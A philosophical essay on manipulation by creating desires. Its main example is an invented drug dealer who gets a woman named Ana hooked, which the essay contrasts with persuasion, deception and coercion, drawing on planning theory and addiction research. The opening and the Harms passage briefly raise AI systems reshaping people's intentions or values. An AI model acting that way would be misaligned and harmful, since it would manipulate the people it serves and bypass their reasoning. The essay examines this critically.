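# Manipulation by creating desires: the drug-dealer case and how it differs from rational persuasion

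## The drug-dealer case and the terms needed to discuss it

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people do that philosophers usually distinguish from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. Lies, guilt trips and nagging are the familiar examples. But one person can also influence what another does by changing what they want, and this raises two questions that the familiar examples tend to hide. How does a new desire lead someone to abandon a plan they had already settled on? And how does creating a desire differ from offering good reasons, if the person does the same thing either way? Critics of advertising complained about manufactured wants in the 1950s, and researchers now have similar worries about recommendation algorithms and AI systems.

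Ana plans to spend Thursday evening, and the 200 euros she has saved, on a bookkeeping course. She also suffers from migraines. An adviser truthfully tells her that a certain medicine would probably prevent them, that it costs 200 euros, and that the clinic that prescribes it opens only on Thursday evenings. Ana thinks this over, skips the course and buys the medicine. Now suppose that she never meets the adviser, and a dealer instead gives her doses of a drug over several weeks until she craves it. On Thursday she skips the course and spends the evening and the money on the drug. Ana gives up the course in both cases, but with the adviser she does so because of something she learned and weighed up, while with the dealer she does so because of a craving that did not come from anything she had weighed up.

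Ana and her dealer are an invented illustration, and no published original of the case has turned up. The closest example is Derek Parfit's, from the book that contains Parfit (1984), *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*; the blog post *unwanted desires 12* (2016) quotes it. Someone says he is about to make your life go better, then injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Parfit uses the example against the theory of welfare on which a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains. On that theory, a desire that someone creates and you promptly satisfy every morning should count as an improvement, which is hard to believe. The example is not about influence, since the man is not trying to get you to skip a course.

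The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and in 1958 compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Galbraith and reports the philosopher Robert Arrington's reply that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) raise a related worry about AI in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, arguing that a system built to serve people's intentions can end up reshaping those intentions, even if it is truthful and coerces nobody. A drug dealer could fit that description too, though their paper doesn't discuss one.

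### Four versions of the dealer

The dealer has several ways of getting Ana's money. In the secret dose, he slips the drug into her coffee at work without her knowing. In the free sample, he hands her the drug openly and says it will help her relax, but keeps quiet about the risk of addiction, which he knows about and she does not. In the open offer, he tells her everything he knows, including how likely she is to end up craving the drug, and she accepts. In the sale to someone already addicted, Ana craved the drug before she met him, and he exploits that desire without creating it by selling her the drug at a price that takes the course money.

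When the dose is secret, Ana may well experience the craving as her own. Mitelut and colleagues discuss the sense of agency, which is psychologists' term for the feeling of being in control of one's actions. It lets people tell whether they moved their own arm or someone else moved it, but they note that it doesn't help people notice when someone else has influenced their goals. Even if Ana examined her feelings carefully, she might find only the desire and no sign that someone else had caused it.

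The open offer needs more care because its two stages differ. Ana hears the facts, considers them and takes the first dose. So far the dealer has done roughly what the adviser did. Some weeks later she gives up the course because she craves the drug, not because of any argument he made. Her reasoning may have led her to accept the risk of a craving, but it did not lead her to conclude that the drug was a better use of Thursday than bookkeeping. People who agree on all the facts of the case can still disagree about whether her earlier consent carries over to the later evening, because that is a moral question.

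### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A belief is a state of taking something to be true, and evidence can correct it. Ana believes that the course starts at seven, and checking the timetable could change her mind. A desire is a state that moves a person towards some outcome, whether or not they judge that outcome good. Once Ana is hooked, she wants the drug even when she thinks it is ruining her.

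A desire is intrinsic if the person wants the thing for its own sake, and derived if they want it as a means to, or an instance of, something they already want. Ana's desire for the medicine is derived. She wants to be rid of her migraines and believes the medicine will stop them, so she would lose the desire if she learned that it does not work. But her craving, as the case describes it, is for the drug itself and not just for relief from feeling ill (real addicts may want both), and correcting her beliefs does not make it go away. Installing a desire means causing a new intrinsic desire by a process that gives the person no reason to have it.

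Max Harms, who works on AI alignment, gives an example of the derived kind in a comment on Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He was driving home and heading for a small town on the way when he learned that an accident had closed the road, so he took a country detour. He says this changed his plan but not his values. Harms would let an AI system tell him that the shop is shut, but he would not let it change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Those stories might be true, which makes it hard to separate counsel cleanly from manipulation. Byrnes himself doubts that there is any principled line between them.

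An intention is a settled plan to act. It guides further reasoning and resists reconsideration. Once Ana has decided on the course, she works out which bus to catch and does not keep asking whether bookkeeping is worth it. Intentions differ from desires because a person thinking clearly can want to do several incompatible things on the same evening but can hardly plan to do them all.

### Persuading, deceiving, coercing, manipulating

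Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them evidence or reasons to assess, as the adviser does with her facts about the medicine. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly describes it as an appeal to people's rational faculties, and keeps moral judgement out of the definition. The categories can therefore overlap. If the adviser had made up her facts, she would arguably still have been giving Ana reasons, though false ones, and so persuading and deceiving her at once.

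Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, or deliberately keeping them in one. The dealer with the free sample deceives Ana by letting her go on thinking the drug is harmless. Deception often leaves a person's goals unchanged. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends drivers who want to go to Pinsk to Minsk instead. In Todd's telling, he perhaps gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. He takes advantage of where the drivers want to go without trying to change it. In Todd's altered version, the man says that a horrible accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so the drivers had better go to Minsk, and they do.

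This case resembles Harms's road closure, except that the man is lying. Todd grants that the man has seemingly changed the drivers' goals, but expects that on learning the truth they would feel duped and probably not manipulated. He suspects this is because the trick is too crude, since it relies on the general habit of trusting what people say and needs no special knowledge of the victims. The distinction between derived and intrinsic desires suggests another explanation. The drivers' new wish to reach Minsk depends on a false belief and would end if they telephoned Pinsk and learned the truth, whereas correct information would not end Ana's desire.

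*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, on which coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives. A dealer who threatened to burn down Ana's flat unless she bought from him would be coercing her. Todd compares two people who want Valerie to hand over money. Cody says to her, "your money or your life", while Rick, a charity worker, tells her about the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Todd suggests that both go through her capacity to reason, though Cody does so only in the sense that he tries to overwhelm it.

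Manipulation, the remaining term, is the hardest to define. Philosophers dispute the exact account, but a working definition is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. The dealer with the secret dose is the clearest of the four examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the subject with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of reasons to give her. It lists ten tactics he might try, such as exaggerating the advantages of his option, making Tonya feel guilty, nagging her, or playing up something she fears. Only the first tactic on the list, charming Tonya into wanting to please him, is openly meant to create a new desire. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats creating desires as a distinct form of manipulation. He describes the manipulator as adjusting a victim's "psychological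 levers", mainly belief, desire and emotion. Irving's tactics mostly adjust Tonya's beliefs and emotions, while the dealer adjusts his victim's desires.

### Influence without lies or threats

The case is useful partly because the adviser and the dealer produce the same behaviour. A record of only Ana's movements and spending would not show which of them she had met, so the difference must lie in how each changed her behaviour. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging when influence is ethical, offers one way to describe that difference. It defines reducing a person's agency as disrupting the link between their intentions or reasoning and what they then do. The distinction depends on the word "reasoning", because the adviser also broke the link between Ana's intention and what she did on Thursday evening, but did so through Ana's own deliberation.

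The other advantage is that the dealer doesn't need to lie or threaten. Many accounts explain manipulation as a kind of trickery or pressure, and many real cases contain both, so it is hard to see what creating a desire contributes by itself. The four versions help to separate its contribution from those of trickery and pressure.

| Version | What Ana knows | Does the dealer deceive her? | Does he create the desire? |
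|---|---|---|---|
| Secret dose | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Free sample | That she is taking a drug | Yes, about the risk | Yes |
| Open offer | The drug and the risk | No | Yes |
| Sale to someone already addicted | The drug and the risk | No | No |

None of the four dealers makes a threat. If the open offer is still objectionable, it isn't because the dealer tricked the buyer. Anyone who thinks the open offer is no worse than the sale to someone already addicted must accept that creating a desire and then exploiting it is no worse than exploiting one that already exists. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* defines manipulation as covert, which easily covers the secret dose but probably excludes the open offer.

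It is unclear whether the dealer also puts pressure on Ana. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." This fits the dealer quite well, since the course still has a free place on Thursday and nobody is stopping Ana from going. But a strong enough craving might make an evening without the drug seem unbearable to her, and then it is less clear that all her alternatives are still acceptable. The dealer would then have achieved something close to coercion without threatening her. How strong a craving has to be to have this effect, and how often drugs produce one that strong, are questions of fact.

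### Everyday manipulation and wholesale reprogramming

Philosophers who write about free will also discuss manipulation, but they generally mean something far more drastic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "global manipulation" for programming or reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, through means such as supernatural intervention or direct engineering of the brain. Most people think the victim has lost their free will. Some philosophers argue from this that if every event, including every human choice, follows from earlier events and the laws of nature, then everyone is in much the same position as the victim, and nobody has free will.

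Todd describes a typical example in which neuroscientists secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and use it to give him desires, including a desire to rob a store. The example is a problem for the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that, roughly, people act freely when they act on desires they want to have. The neuroscientists can also make Jones want to have the desire to rob the store. Frankfurt's view then implies that Jones robs the store freely, which seems wrong to many readers.

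Like the neuroscientists, the dealer works directly on the brain, at least when he gives the drug secretly. Todd remarks that the neuroscientists manipulate Jones as an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine, and that it would be odd to call them manipulative people, because they have no personal dealings with him. One could say the same of a dealer who doses a stranger's coffee, but it is less convincing when he gives Ana a free sample, because he relies on her trust.

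Ana differs from Jones because the dealer leaves most of her mind unchanged. He adds a single desire, but she keeps her beliefs about the course and her reasons for choosing it, and she can wish the craving were gone. A thoroughly reprogrammed person has no such basis for objecting. Byrnes observes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that brainwashing, if it works, always leaves its victim glad of it afterwards. Ana may not be happy about what the dealer did. On Thursday evening she may still intend to go to her course, and that intention would conflict with the craving.

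## How a new desire defeats an intention already formed

The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that intentions are a separate kind of mental state from desires, with their own function. If an intention were only a strong desire, what Ana did on Thursday would be easy to explain: she wanted to go to the course, then came to want the drug more, and acted on the stronger desire. Bratman's account helps show at what points a craving can change what Ana does.

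### What a plan does

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people make plans instead of deciding each thing as it comes up. Thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later ones. Because Ana has settled on the course, she can turn down an extra shift on Thursday and tell her sister not to visit.

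A plan then shapes later thinking. It gives Ana problems to solve, such as which bus to catch, and rules out some of the solutions. Bratman's example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He needs to get to the airport, but he can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to see an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he chooses by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His desires still help him choose, but only among the options his plans leave open.

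People also tend to keep a plan once they have made it. They will normally not reconsider, Bratman writes, "except in the face of some relevant change of belief or desire." He discusses only changes of belief in detail, and assumes that the person's intrinsic desires stay the same. Ana would have to reconsider if she learned that the course was full, but not if she learned that the teacher was excellent. Other discoveries give a person some reason to reconsider without forcing them to. Bratman's examples are arriving at a theatre to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, and learning on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead. People usually decide by habit whether to reconsider, since nobody can keep stopping to deliberate about whether to deliberate. Bratman thinks it can be reasonable to stick to a plan that one would have dropped on a fresh look, provided the gain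 from changing would not have been worth the trouble of reconsidering. If the gain is obviously worth the trouble, a person should reconsider.

The adviser's news about the medicine is much like the news about the string quartet, because Ana learns of an attractive alternative in both cases. Bratman sets aside cases like the dealer's, but nothing in his description of intentions excludes them. A craving is a relevant change of desire, and intentions normally give way to such changes. Someone might object that Bratman judges the habit of planning by how well it serves "rational desires", and that a craving from a spiked coffee isn't one. This objection may be right about whether Ana should give up the course, but it doesn't make her any less likely to do so.

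### Resolutions and judgment shift

People form some intentions specifically to withstand desires. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, calls these resolutions. For example, a person may decide in the morning to work all evening because they expect other things to look more appealing by then. Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Philosophers have more often identified it with akrasia, acting against one's own judgment of what is best. May and Holton, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, separate the two with a smoker who admits that she would do better to stop but has never planned to. She is akratic, but on Holton's account she isn't weak-willed because she has no resolution to break. Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that Holton later became less sure that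 his account matches what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will".

The distinction matters for Ana because people can only resolve against a desire they expect. When the dealer puts the drug in her coffee, she has no reason to expect a craving, so her plan for Thursday is an ordinary intention and not a resolution against the drug. On Holton's definition, she isn't weak-willed if she drops the plan. He would call someone who abandons an ordinary plan for a new desire fickle, and even that seems harsh here. The secret dose also takes away a chance she has in the open offer, where she knows that a craving may come and can resolve in advance to resist it.

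Resolutions often fail because the person's judgment changes at the moment of temptation, which Holton calls judgment shift in his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. Schwenkler argues in *How Temptation Works* that this happens because people's valuations tend to fall in line with what they expect themselves to do. Someone who expects to have a second glass of wine comes to think it worth having, since otherwise he would have to regard his own choice as stupid. In one of Holton's examples, Homer resolves to start running on Saturday morning. When the alarm goes off, the bed is comfortable, the week has been draining, and starting next weekend seems just as good, so if he stays in bed he will be doing what he now thinks best.

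Holton's remedy is to avoid reopening the question. A person can recall a resolution, and even the reasons for it, without suspending it. Holton compares suspending it to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. As evidence he cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which young children could ring a bell and get one cookie or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see the cookies did much worse at waiting, whether they were looking at the one or the two, although Mischel had expected the sight to help. Many of those who succeeded covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider. This is plausible, but Mischel measured how long they waited, not whether they reconsidered.

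On Holton's account, a resolution pairs an intention to do something with a second intention not to be deflected from it. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman also objects that this second intention does not protect the first from temptation. If a craving can change Ana's mind about the course, it is hard to see why it could not also change her mind about staying firm.

Judgment shift may also be the wrong model for drug cravings. According to the review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks judgment shift is typical of ordinary temptation but not of addiction, where people often break their resolution and act against their own judgment at the same time. A craving could therefore lead Ana to the dealer either by changing her judgment or by making her act against it.

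### Breaking the plan or reopening it

To bypass someone's reasoning is to cause their behaviour without involving that reasoning, or without involving the relevant part of it. A craving can do this in at least four ways, each of which bypasses a different part.

Sometimes Ana gives in to the craving without changing her mind. At six on Thursday she still means to go to the course and still thinks it the better use of the evening, but she goes to the dealer anyway. Neither her judgment nor the plan she based on it helps produce what she does. "Bypassing her reasoning" describes this case well, as long as it doesn't suggest that she was helpless. Burdman's *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction* cites experiments and treatment programmes in which addicted people refrained from using when they had the right incentives, although philosophers have often written as if addicts' desires were irresistible.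 Holton similarly compares willpower to squeezing a handgrip, which most people release because it hurts, well before their muscles fail. If Ana gives in like this, her decision is about whether to keep resisting, not whether bookkeeping is worthwhile.

The craving may instead make her reconsider her intention. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns Bratman's account into a design for an artificial agent. In this design, a compatibility filter removes options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, and a filter override lets some of those options through to be weighed anyway. Ana's plan for the course would normally rule out visiting the dealer on Thursday, but the craving makes the visit an option again, though she has not yet changed her mind. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes reconsidering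 an intention from revising it, and lists a change in desires, such as no longer enjoying Broadway musicals, among the things that can prompt someone to reconsider.

Cariani also explains why this step is open to abuse, though that isn't his topic. The override is useful only if it takes much less computation than full deliberation, so it can't reliably predict what full deliberation would conclude, and it will sometimes reopen questions that were better left closed. A recurring craving gives it more chances to do so. Burdman reports that addictive desires recur very often through the day, and that the time of day, a bad mood or an object associated with the drug can trigger them. Suppose that Ana reconsiders ten times before Thursday evening, and that each time she has a 90 percent chance of keeping to her plan. If the occasions are independent, her chance of keeping to it throughout is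 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The figures are invented, and real occasions are unlikely to be independent, but a craving that would fail to change her mind on most occasions can still be likely to change it at least once.

When Ana does reconsider, the craving counts as one of the things she wants. She may reason from it, without any mistake, that she would get great satisfaction from the drug, can afford it, and can take the course another year. The dealer has bypassed only the part of her reasoning that would assess whether the drug is worth wanting. If judgment shift also sets in, and she persuades herself that the course was never much good, then the craving has distorted her reasoning too, but the case doesn't depend on this additional fault.

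The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty for defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The definition fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a hidden message makes people buy a drink without thinking. Irving's ten tactics also look like manipulation, but none of them shuts out Tonya's deliberation so completely. Ana's deliberation may be more intact than Tonya's, because the dealer needn't mislead or hurry her.

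### Steering the means and filling the gaps

Plans leave details open. Bratman and his co-authors note that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan simply to buy the book, since one might pay by card. Suppose that Ana has decided to take the course but not how to pay for it. The craving could lead her to pay in instalments, so that she still has her 200 euros for the dealer. She would still attend every class as planned, but she would have chosen how to pay partly to satisfy a desire that the dealer created.

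The plan survives in that version, but Schwenkler describes how the same openness can ruin a plan. He decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He goes out for coffee, answers some emails, looks at his bookshelf and tidies his bibliography. Any of these could be part of a productive morning, and he never takes back his decision to write, but by the end he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. This can happen because his decision to finish the section didn't fix exactly what he had to do and avoid. Ana could likewise decide to visit the dealer "on the way" to the course and arrive with only twenty minutes left.

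Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton both overlook this kind of temptation, and that refusing to reconsider is no defence against it. This seems right about Ana. She could follow Holton's advice perfectly, never asking herself whether to give up the course, and still miss most of it. The craving has changed what she does without making her ask that question, although she has been reasoning all along about buses, money and how long a short visit takes.

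Ana may also have had no plan for Thursday. The 1988 paper describes plans that leave some hours of the day free, and a craving can fill a free evening without defeating an earlier intention. Once she has decided to see the dealer, though, that decision is an intention like any other. If a friend tells her on Wednesday about a bookkeeping course the next evening, she may dismiss it because she is busy. The stability of intentions now protects the visit to the dealer, as it would have protected the course if she had heard of it first. The manipulation bypassed only her assessment of whether the drug was worth wanting, and someone who looked for broken plans in her week would find none.

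### Correcting the belief

To compare the dealer with the adviser in matching cases, suppose that the dealer gets Ana hooked on the migraine medicine itself. Suppose also, as Cariani does for definiteness, that deliberation works by calculating expected value. All the numbers here are invented, and the values measure how much things matter to Ana. The course is worth 10 to her after subtracting its fee. The medicine costs 3, relief from migraines is worth 15, and at first she believes that the medicine has a 0.1 chance of working. The medicine's expected value is 0.1 × 15 − 3 = −1.5, so she plans to take the course.

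The adviser raises that probability to 0.9, so the medicine's expected value becomes 0.9 × 15 − 3 = 10.5. The dealer leaves the probability at 0.1 but gives Ana a craving. Satisfying it is worth 12, so the total is also −1.5 + 12 = 10.5. In both cases the medicine is now worth slightly more to Ana than the course, and she switches.

Now suppose that a specialist convinces her that the medicine really does help only one patient in ten.

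| Ana's situation | Believed chance of relief | Worth of satisfying the craving | Value of the medicine | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone influences her | 0.1 | 0 | −1.5 | Course |
| After the adviser | 0.9 | 0 | 10.5 | Medicine |
| After the adviser, then the specialist | 0.1 | 0 | −1.5 | Course |
| After the dealer | 0.1 | 12 | 10.5 | Medicine |
| After the dealer, then the specialist | 0.1 | 12 | 10.5 | Medicine |

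The adviser and the dealer each added 12 to the value of the medicine. The adviser's 12 came from a belief (0.8 × 15 = 12), so it disappears when the belief returns to its original level. The dealer's 12 never depended on the belief, so the specialist's information does not change it. Ana's response to the correction, unlike her spending alone, would show which of the two had influenced her.

The correction has to reverse what the influence changed. If the specialist said that the medicine never works, its value to the dealer's Ana would be 12 − 3 = 9, and she too would go back to the course, even with her craving as strong as ever. An observer might wrongly conclude that she had only been misinformed. If the specialist instead lowers the adviser's figure only from 0.9 to 0.8, the medicine is worth 9 to the adviser's Ana and the course 10, but by now she has an appointment at the clinic and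 has rearranged her evening. Her new plan resists reconsideration just as the old one did, and on Bratman's account she might reasonably not reopen it for a gain of 1. She would then carry on despite the correction, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she had a craving. The test also cannot separate honesty from lying, because Ana would respond to the specialist in the same way if the adviser had made up the 0.9.

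Real cravings seem to survive correction better than most desires. Burdman's paper compares them with ordinary desires, which tend to weaken over time when they conflict with a person's judgments or lead to bad experiences. His invented character Emilio loved hunting as a boy, came to think it wrong and gradually stopped wanting to do it. Addictive desires are much more stubborn, and Burdman calls them "recalcitrant". He opens with an incident in Buenos Aires in February 2022, when nearly a hundred people took cocaine that contained traces of a far more dangerous drug. Twenty-four of them died. Three survivors were back in hospital a day after leaving it because they had used the rest of the same batch, though the first poisoning was surely as forceful a correction as anyone could get. Burdman is cautious about the case, since he has to assume that the three were addicted, and he allows that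 they may have persuaded themselves it would be safe this time. The more general evidence that people go on wanting drugs for years while judging them harmful supports him better than this incident does.

His account also suggests that a single large number represents a craving poorly. In the studies he cites, people seldom rate their cravings near the top of the scale. He thinks these desires are distinctive because they last and keep returning. A more realistic model would assign a smaller number to Ana's craving each time it returned, and much of the damage would come from how often she had to reconsider.

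### The objection that persuasion overturns intentions too

The adviser also got Ana to give up a plan she had settled on. If the dealer wrongs her by defeating an intention, the adviser might seem to do the same, and to differ only in that people approve of medicine.

The usual reply is that the adviser addressed Ana's reasons for forming her intention. She had preferred the course partly because she thought the medicine hardly ever worked, and the adviser gave her evidence that it worked. Holton says in a footnote that someone who gives up a resolution because they have become convinced it rested on a false premise is not weak-willed, even if the conviction is unreasonable. But the conviction must not be a rationalisation caused by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. If Ana's craving had made her believe that the medicine worked, that belief would not excuse her.

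This reply needs care, because Ana's desires were also part of the grounds for her plan. Bratman says that a person's reasons for an intention essentially include intrinsic desires, so the dealer also changed those grounds when he gave her a craving. The difference between him and the adviser must therefore lie in how they changed them. The adviser offered evidence, which Ana could have checked, found weak and rejected, keeping her estimate at 0.1. A dose of a drug is no evidence that the drug is worth having, so it gave her nothing to check. Some philosophers will answer that reasons can never support an intrinsic desire, so the same is true of every new desire, including a harmless taste for opera. If they are right, it will be harder to say how the dealer differs from someone who takes a friend to the opera. But their view doesn't support the objection that the dealer is no different from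 the adviser.

Cases that mix a created desire with a true fact are harder to classify. Schwenkler describes ordinary temptation as a devil on his shoulder who talks up the pleasures of watching football and reminds him that his deadline is far off and that other authors will probably be late. All of this may be true, and a dealer could use the truth in the same way. Suppose that Ana's craving is worth only 10, so that the medicine is worth 8.5 to her and she still means to take the course. The dealer tells her, correctly, that the course will run again in spring. Since she can now put it off, taking it this Thursday is worth only 8, and she buys the medicine. Without the craving, the news about the spring course would not have come close to changing her mind. But if she then heard that the spring course had been cancelled, she would return to her original plan, just as the adviser's Ana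 did. By the correction test, the dealer would seem to have persuaded her with a fact, even though the fact worked only because of the craving he had created.

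## How drugs produce wanting, and how often they do

So far we have assumed that the dealer's doses give Ana a desire that rests on no belief. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that real drugs work like this in some people. They call their account the incentive-sensitisation theory, and *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence for it.

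Researchers once usually explained addiction by saying that people take a drug first for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal. This doesn't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also doesn't explain why people who have come through withdrawal often relapse months or years later.

### Wanting more without liking more

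Robinson and Berridge separate wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. Experiments on rats contradicted the belief of most neuroscientists in the 1980s that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking from their faces. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward regions no longer ate or drank voluntarily, and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips when someone put a sugar solution in their mouths.

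Addictive drugs can increase wanting. Repeated doses with gaps between them can sensitise the dopamine system, making it react more and more strongly to the drug and to cues such as the place where the person takes it. Sensitisation happens only in some individuals, depending on factors such as genes, sex and history of stress, and it can last for years after the final dose. According to incentive-sensitisation theory, a sensitised person wants the drug more and more, especially when a cue is present, while their liking for it stays the same or declines.

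*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge 2014) describes an experiment in which Cindy Wyvell, working with Berridge, separated wanting from pleasure. On some days her rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and on others they heard a sound whenever free sugar arrived. She then injected tiny amounts of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into the brains of some rats and an inert substance into the brains of the others. Afterward she watched how often they pressed the lever, which no longer delivered sugar. While the chamber was quiet, the two groups pressed equally often. When the sound came on, both pressed more, but the amphetamine rats pressed over four times as often as before and over 50 percent more than the others. The effect came and went with the sound. Yet when the rats tasted sugar, the amphetamine group's faces showed no more pleasure than the other group's.

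In a second experiment, Wyvell gave rats amphetamine, then kept them off it for ten days. The sound still made them press twice as often as rats that had never had the drug. This is closer to Ana's position on Thursday, when she may have no drug in her body but passes the corner where the dealer usually stands.

The human evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without conscious desire. If they are right, a drug could draw Ana towards the dealer without her noticing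 a craving.

Doctors have also created desires by accident while treating Parkinson's disease. Some drugs for this movement disorder stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 percent of the patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Patients develop these urges without anyone giving them a reason to gamble.

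### Whether a craving rests on a belief

A rival theory would change how we should classify the dealer's case. On this view, dopamine is a learning signal that the brain releases when something turns out better than expected. A drug that releases dopamine directly makes the drug seem, each time, far more pleasant than expected. Addicts would then want the drug because, at some level, they overestimate how pleasant it is. Ana's craving would be a derived desire based on a false belief, and the dealer would resemble the man who sends drivers to Minsk.

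Holton and Berridge answer with Wyvell's rats. The rats learned nothing new from the sound about how good sugar was, and their extra effort stopped when the sound did. It is hard to believe that their opinion of sugar rose and fell so quickly. Rats without dopamine could also still learn that a food had begun to make them sick, so this kind of learning doesn't seem to depend on dopamine. The reply is good, but it may not be decisive, since defenders of the rival theory can say that the beliefs in question are partial or implicit. Such a belief might persist whatever a specialist told Ana. Her craving could then survive correction on either theory, and the correction test from the previous section would not distinguish the two.

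Holton and Berridge also show how a brain could form desires without forming beliefs. Suppose that an animal tries a food several times and needs to match its desire to the food's average goodness. It doesn't have to remember every sample. After n samples it can update a running average with the value V of the next one:

new average = old average + (V − old average) / (n + 1)

One system in the brain calculates the correction, which is the last term, and signals it to a second system, which adds it to the desire for whatever the animal is consuming. With ordinary food, the corrections tend to shrink as the average settles. Holton and Berridge propose that dopamine carries the signal and that addictive drugs boost it artificially. In an invented example, suppose a drug is worth 5 to the animal, and the average and the desire are both already at 5. The correct signal is 0, but suppose each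 dose raises it to 2. After ten doses the animal's desire has reached 25, though the drug is still worth 5 and the animal has formed no belief about it in the process.

In this model, the second system attaches the signal to whatever it identifies as the thing being consumed. If the dealer secretly puts the drug in Ana's coffee, she should come to want the coffee, or perhaps the office kitchen. Holton and Berridge report that some smokers prefer puffing on nicotine-free cigarettes to receiving nicotine through a drip, and that cocaine users sometimes scrabble for white specks that turn out to be sugar or pebbles. To profit from Ana's craving, the dealer would have to let her connect it with something that only he sells.

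Holton and Berridge conclude that a craving of this kind is an irrational intrinsic desire, because a system that normally fits desires to benefits has malfunctioned. This suggests one difference from the taste for opera in the previous section, since someone who comes to love opera has usually benefited from going, and their desire grew in response to that benefit.

### The dispute about heroin

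Most of the early evidence for incentive sensitisation came from amphetamine and cocaine, and critics doubt that the theory applies to opioids such as heroin. Robinson and Berridge (2026) set out the objections and reply to them in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* David Nutt and colleagues had pointed to brain scans of dependent users, who got a high from injected heroin without any detectable release of dopamine. Aldo Badiani and colleagues had found that both people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere, and argued that one theory was unlikely to explain both addictions.

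Robinson and Berridge reply that the people in the negative scans were long-term users on methadone, tested a day after their last dose, when tolerance can hide sensitisation. The scans are also insensitive. In a different study, morphine changed the scan reading by only 8 or 9 percent, but they calculate that this could reflect close to a fivefold rise in dopamine. They accept the finding about preferred settings, but say that their theory is about why some users become compulsive, not where people use drugs.

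They admit that the scanning evidence in humans is scant and somewhat contradictory. Their explanation of the negative scans is reasonable, but it only removes an objection. Their positive evidence comes mainly from animal experiments and from studies in which pictures or other reminders of heroin activated reward regions in users' brains and made them crave it. The evidence for a craving that doesn't depend on belief is therefore stronger for stimulants than for heroin.

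### Compulsion or choice

People have long described addiction as a loss of control. In a passage that William James made famous, an alcoholic says that if a keg of rum were in one corner of a room and a cannon were firing constantly between him and the keg, he could not stop himself from crossing. Holton and Berridge remark that real addicts go around the cannon fire or wait for a lull. Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, also rejects the idea that cravings are irresistible, and says that others agree, including Bennett Foddy, Julian Savulescu, Holton and Berridge. The remaining disagreement is about whether addictive desires are abnormal in some other way.

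The psychologist Gene Heyman has made the best-known empirical case that addicts choose to use drugs. *Addictive actions* (Henden 2012) describes a treatment programme that Heyman uses as evidence. Cocaine addicts who passed urine tests earned vouchers for modest goods such as cinema passes and sports equipment. The vouchers grew more valuable with each week of abstinence and fell back to their lowest value after a positive test. These patients abstained significantly more often than patients who received ordinary counselling or who got vouchers regardless of their test results. In a later study, the share of voucher patients who were drug-free rose from 60 to almost 80 percent over the year after the vouchers stopped. Other addicts respond to larger incentives. Airline pilots and anaesthetists who face random tests, and dismissal if they fail one, are remarkably good at giving up drugs.

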